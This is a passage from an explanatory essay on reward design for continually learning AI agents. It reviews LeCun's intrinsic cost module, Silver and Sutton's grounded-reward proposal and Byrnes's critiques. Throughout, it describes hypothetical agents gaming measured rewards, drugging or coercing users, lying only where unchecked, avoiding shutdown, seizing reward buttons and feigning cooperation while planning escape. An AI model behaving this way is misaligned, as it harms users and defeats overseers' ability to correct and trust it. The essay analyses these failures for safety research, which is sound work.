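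LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could include equivalents of pain, when there is too much force on its limbs, and hunger, when its battery is low. It could also include curiosity, a drive to stand up and walk, and social drives, such as enjoying people's company and finding their pain unpleasant. A module called the configurator can adjust the intrinsic cost to suit the situation. LeCun's design therefore has both a scoring rule fixed by the designers and hardwired detectors.

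He argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Freezing the module stops the robot from redefining pain as pleasure, but it can't rule out goal misgeneralisation, because the robot's choices also depend on the critic, which keeps learning. The CoinRun agent misgeneralised even though its reward function never changed.

LeCun's intrinsic cost module is also hard to combine with a world model that learns. One of Byrnes's readers noted that the module seems to receive the agent's internal description of the world, not raw camera images. Byrnes replied that he didn't understand how a frozen module could continue to interpret a description that keeps changing. This is Millidge's objection to hardcoded utility functions, and it applies to LeCun's design because the module has to score imagined futures as well as the present. Another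 reader suggested slowing the world model's learning so that everything else could keep up, perhaps so much that the model changed little in five years, but that would remove much of the appeal of a learning agent.

### Scoring kindness

Byrnes mainly objects to the drives LeCun would put in the module. An agent that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging, and a curious agent has a reason to make sure nobody can confine it to dull work. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any long-term goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives an agent similar reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off.

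LeCun's social drives are supposed to counteract this, but his paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guessed how someone might build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" The designers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

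An agent could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin so that they kept thanking it. It might also find that films of happy people raise the score, start making its own, and discover that certain strange textures raise the score even further. The critic can also rate an unprecedented plan far too highly. An agent that searches widely for high-scoring plans is likely to find both kinds of error.

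Byrnes acknowledged that he was criticising his own reconstruction of LeCun's idea, so he did not show that every version of it would fail. One reader suggested first training the network on a large amount of video so that it would understand people's feelings better. Byrnes had assumed that designers would do something like that, and didn't think it would solve the hard part. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to the architecture in response to his objections. His criticism is strongest as a challenge to LeCun's claim that the design would make AI controllable, because listing desirable drives doesn't explain how to build them.

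### Rewards from measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that learning from human data can produce competent machines but probably not superhuman ones. They expect future agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. As an early example, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

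They base their proposal for rewards on the difference between judging an action in advance and measuring its result. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty provides what they call a grounded reward. An agent that learned only from experts' ratings could never discover a recipe that works better than the experts expect. Other grounded signals include exam results, heart rate, profit, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels in the air.

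Games have a single, precise reward, but a general assistant has to pursue whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network could take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might return the user's exam results. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network.

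Suppose the network starts with this reward for fitness:

reward = w · (steps / 10,000) + (1 − w) · (hours slept / 8)

With w at 0.5, a day with 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 0.975, and a day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 0.9, so the agent encourages the longer walk. If the user complains of tiredness and the network lowers w to 0.3, the first day earns 0.885 and the second 0.94, so the agent starts to encourage sleep instead. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. The agent learns to increase the measured reward, while the network learns to choose rewards that satisfy the user. A small amount of user feedback could direct a large amount of learning this way.

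The arrangement resembles the experiments of Singh and colleagues, with the user's satisfaction as the fitness function and the network's output as the reward. But the agents in those experiments could not influence how the researchers calculated fitness, whereas an assistant talks to the user whose satisfaction it is supposed to raise.

The network is a learned reward model, so under Silver and Sutton's proposal an agent still needs reward, but its makers don't have to specify it in advance.

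### Exploiting the measurements

Byrnes agrees with much of the paper but not with its plan for steering agents. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers what a very capable agent could do to raise each measurement.

| Measurement | What the user wants | What could also raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on a wearable tracker | To walk more | Attaching the tracker to a paint shaker |
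| Hours of sleep | To rest well | Drugging the user |
| Spanish exam results in five years | To speak Spanish | Bribing or threatening the examiner |
| The user's feedback | To get good help | Forcing the user to give positive feedback |

In the fitness example, a paint shaker that registered 100,000 steps would add 3 points to the reward even with w at 0.3. If the network responded by lowering w to 0, the whole reward would depend on sleep, which the agent could raise with drugs. Byrnes makes a similar point about a network that can choose among combinations of 100 measurements, a set of possible rewards he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If the agent causes a disaster whichever one it maximises, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

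Silver had anticipated part of this objection on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He imagined a machine whose overall goal was to support human well-being. If it began making too many paperclips, it would detect people's distress and switch to a different combination of measurements. Silver added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

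Silver's answer works as long as the feedback arrives and the agent can't control it. An agent that judges plans by its present reward has a reason to avoid complaints, because a complaint would change that reward. It can avoid them by helping the user, as Silver wants, or by preventing the user from complaining. Today's assistants have few ways to prevent complaints. Byrnes's argument is about agents that could, and he is right that Silver and Sutton don't explain how to stop them.

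### Why a penalty for lying may teach concealment

Byrnes's more general argument covers nearly every reward function in the research literature. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the outside world. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he gives the example of a penalty for lying. The reward function can penalise only the lies it detects, so this penalty, which sounds sensible, is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous.

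Suppose the hospital robot earns 10 points for reporting a delivery, loses 3 for making the trip, and loses 50 if somebody catches it in a false report. An honest report is worth 7. If staff check one report in ten at random, a false report is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the robot scores higher by being honest. Now suppose one ward in ten checks every report and the others never do. A robot that has learned which ward checks can be honest there and lie everywhere else, for an average of 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 would make no difference, because the robot would never incur it.

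Unpredictable checks solve the problem in this example, but they would be much harder to arrange for an AGI that worked on long projects and understood its supervisors well. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes expects such an AGI to start by breaking rules in small, plausibly deniable ways. Undetected rule-breaking would keep leading to reward, so training would strengthen the tendency until the AGI was pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather power.

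This requires the AGI to sometimes cheat without being detected during training, because otherwise training would not favour concealment over honesty. The best evidence that the danger is realistic comes from Højmark and colleagues' study of o3 snapshots, where the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. But o3 is a language model, and the experiment didn't show it planning to escape or seize power.

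### Objections to Byrnes's argument

Developers already deal with bad rewards by watching what an agent does, switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes accepts that this works well and will for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan around the possibility that its developers will intervene, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. There might be warnings first, such as a clumsy attempt at concealment, but he expects developers to train away the visible symptoms and carry on.

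Another response is to state the goal in words and have a language model judge the agent. Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that rewards for future agents will be written in code, not natural language, so the old failures will return. This argument is too simple, because code can call a language model, as rubric-based rewards already do. His better argument is that a learned judge changes how an agent can exploit a reward but doesn't prevent it. For instance, a language model trained too hard against a learned reward model may print "bean" over and over. Byrnes concedes that such tricks don't show dangerous competence. It is an open question whether a much better planner would find tricks that do.

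Designers could also reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, so that an agent would gain nothing from a long plan to seize power. Researchers at DeepMind have studied a related technique called MONA. Byrnes agrees that short-term rewards might reduce the danger, but they would also remove the ability to make good long-term plans, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's agents. He thinks long-term goals are probably necessary for AGI. If he is wrong, short-term rewards are one of the more practical safeguards.

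A more hopeful objection is that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will get into the habit and cooperate in the other 5% too. Byrnes thinks this intuition comes from human social instincts. In his example, an observer without those instincts who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but doesn't come to feel that one ought to queue. Byrnes again makes an exception for language models, so the objection is stronger for an AGI that gets much of its ability from imitation than for one that learns as Silver and Sutton propose.

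In the most detailed challenge, a reader argued that reward hacking might stop agents from becoming dangerous. AlphaZero became superhuman in games where cheating was nearly impossible. An agent trained to do research might instead learn to write papers that look good but don't work, so its developers would have to solve reward hacking before they could get a very capable agent.

Byrnes replied that the developers could wait to give the reward. For example, they could ask an AI to make a billion dollars and press a reward button only when they were sure the money was in the bank. This would require an AI that can learn from rare rewards, which he expects any AGI to be able to do. The AI would have a strong reason to do the job properly until it could seize the button.

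The reader answered that the job would be done as intended only if the AI passed up any chance to seize the button, which already requires progress on alignment. They also thought that people could check most valuable work, perhaps including alignment research. Byrnes disagreed about alignment research, because experts have argued for years without settling who is right. His reply shows that reward hacking need not hold back progress on tasks with a clear result. It is less convincing for work whose quality nobody can establish even later, where a flawed reward could limit an agent's abilities as well as its good intentions.

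### Sympathy and pride

If a reward for visible behaviour can't distinguish honesty from successful deception, a designer might try rewarding what goes on inside the agent. Curiosity already works this way, because whether an observation is surprising depends on what the agent expected. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that human social instincts work this way too. He uses the term Sympathy Reward for the pleasure or displeasure people feel when they believe a friend is happy or suffering, even if the friend is far away.

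Byrnes illustrates the difference with a hypothetical deal. If he presses a button, an imaginary being called Omega will destroy a distant planet of peaceful aliens and give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody will ever find out. Byrnes would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering would be unpleasant in itself. An AGI with a behaviorist reward would receive no penalty for accepting.

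Byrnes's explanation extends his account of how the word "spider" can cause a flinch. Hardwired detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and a predictor learns which thoughts go with them. Suppose the predictor has learned to respond to the thought of a suffering friend with a strength of 0.8. If it kept learning while the friend was away, each thought of the friend would count as a false alarm, because the hardwired detectors would not fire. With the learning rule from the spider example, three such thoughts would reduce the response to 0.1. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by updating the predictor only when another person is present, although the predictor still responds to thoughts the rest of the time.

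Approval Reward is the pleasure of being admired by people one likes or looks up to. Byrnes thinks people also get a weaker version of it, perhaps thousands of times a day, by imagining how they would look to those people. He considers this part of what people call pride. A person can therefore feel good about being honest when nobody is watching. An AGI with a similar reward might find lying unpleasant even if nobody detected it.

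Wanting approval doesn't always make people kind, however. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud of mocking a stranger in skinny ones. Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow can also lead to ordinary scheming and deception. An AGI's behaviour would depend on whose approval it valued and what those people admired.

No one has written the code for either reward. Programmers would need hardwired detectors for people, a way to identify the relevant thoughts in a network that keeps learning, and a suitable strength for each drive. Byrnes says he wouldn't know how to set the strengths without trial and error, and testing might not reveal every problem. For instance, an AI might feel compassion for other AIs but not for people. An agent could also learn to avoid the thoughts that bring a penalty, much as people can avoid thinking about suffering.

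The evidence for these rewards is that people have something like them and are often kind. That supports the view that general intelligence and concern for others can go together, but it does not support Byrnes's particular mechanism, which he presents as a hypothesis that needs experiments and detailed maps of the brain. He also allows that kindness might require a human body and upbringing, which would be difficult to give an AI. Nobody has shown that an artificial agent trained with Sympathy or Approval Reward becomes kind.

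### Limiting what reward can change

Byrnes also suggests stopping reward from changing an agent's desires beyond a certain point, so that they don't come to fit the reward function's mistakes. Suppose the hospital robot has come to value delivering medicine and then discovers that it can type +10 into the computer that sends its rewards. It may learn to value doing so unless its designers have frozen its desires, in which case it may keep delivering medicine.

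But a robot with frozen desires can't correct a mistaken one, such as a preference for the end of the corridor. Its goals would depend heavily on what it happened to experience before the freeze, and it would have to apply them to situations it had never met. Byrnes thinks freezing everything after a fixed time is too crude. He prefers to limit particular kinds of update in particular situations, as he believes the brain does for sympathy. He has not worked out which updates an AGI's designers should limit, and says he has no elegant solution.

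He has also suggested giving an agent desires about how it reaches a goal, so that it doesn't judge plans only by their final results. A paperclip-making AI could give each plan one score for how well it fits the idea of making many paperclips and another for how well it fits the idea of people remaining in control. A plan to take power from people and return it later would do badly on the second score, even though people would be in control at the end. But the designers would still have to find the concept of "people remaining in control" inside the AI and make sure that no strange plan could match it by accident.

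One of Byrnes's readers proposed a different approach, which is to make agents averse to risk by applying this formula to whatever they value, w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

If α is 1, a guaranteed payment of 1 has a utility of about 0.63. A successful rebellion that brought the agent a million would have a utility of almost 1. With a 50% chance of success, rebelling would have an expected utility of only about 0.5, so the agent would prefer the payment. At 70%, it would rebel unless the payment increased. The reader argued that the agent's other values would hardly matter, because designers could pay it to cooperate whatever it wanted. Such payments may be useful when a rebellion is risky, but they depend on training the agent to be risk-averse in the intended way, including in situations far outside its training.

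### Two new companies

Investors are now funding agents of this kind on a large scale. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest ever seed investment. One of its six new cofounders, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and will lead it at Ineffable.

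Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. He regards language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. The stated goal doesn't specify what an agent would be rewarded for. Rewarding surprising discoveries and rewarding experiments that benefit people could both lead to new knowledge but produce very different agents.

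Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which also aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

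Neither company appears to have published the reward function it intends to use. The chapter by Silver and Sutton is the closest thing to a public plan, but it sketches the user-guided network as one possible approach, not as either company's design. Byrnes complains that such omissions are typical of the field, where a 300-page textbook may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. The omission matters especially for these two companies because their agents are meant to keep learning indefinitely.
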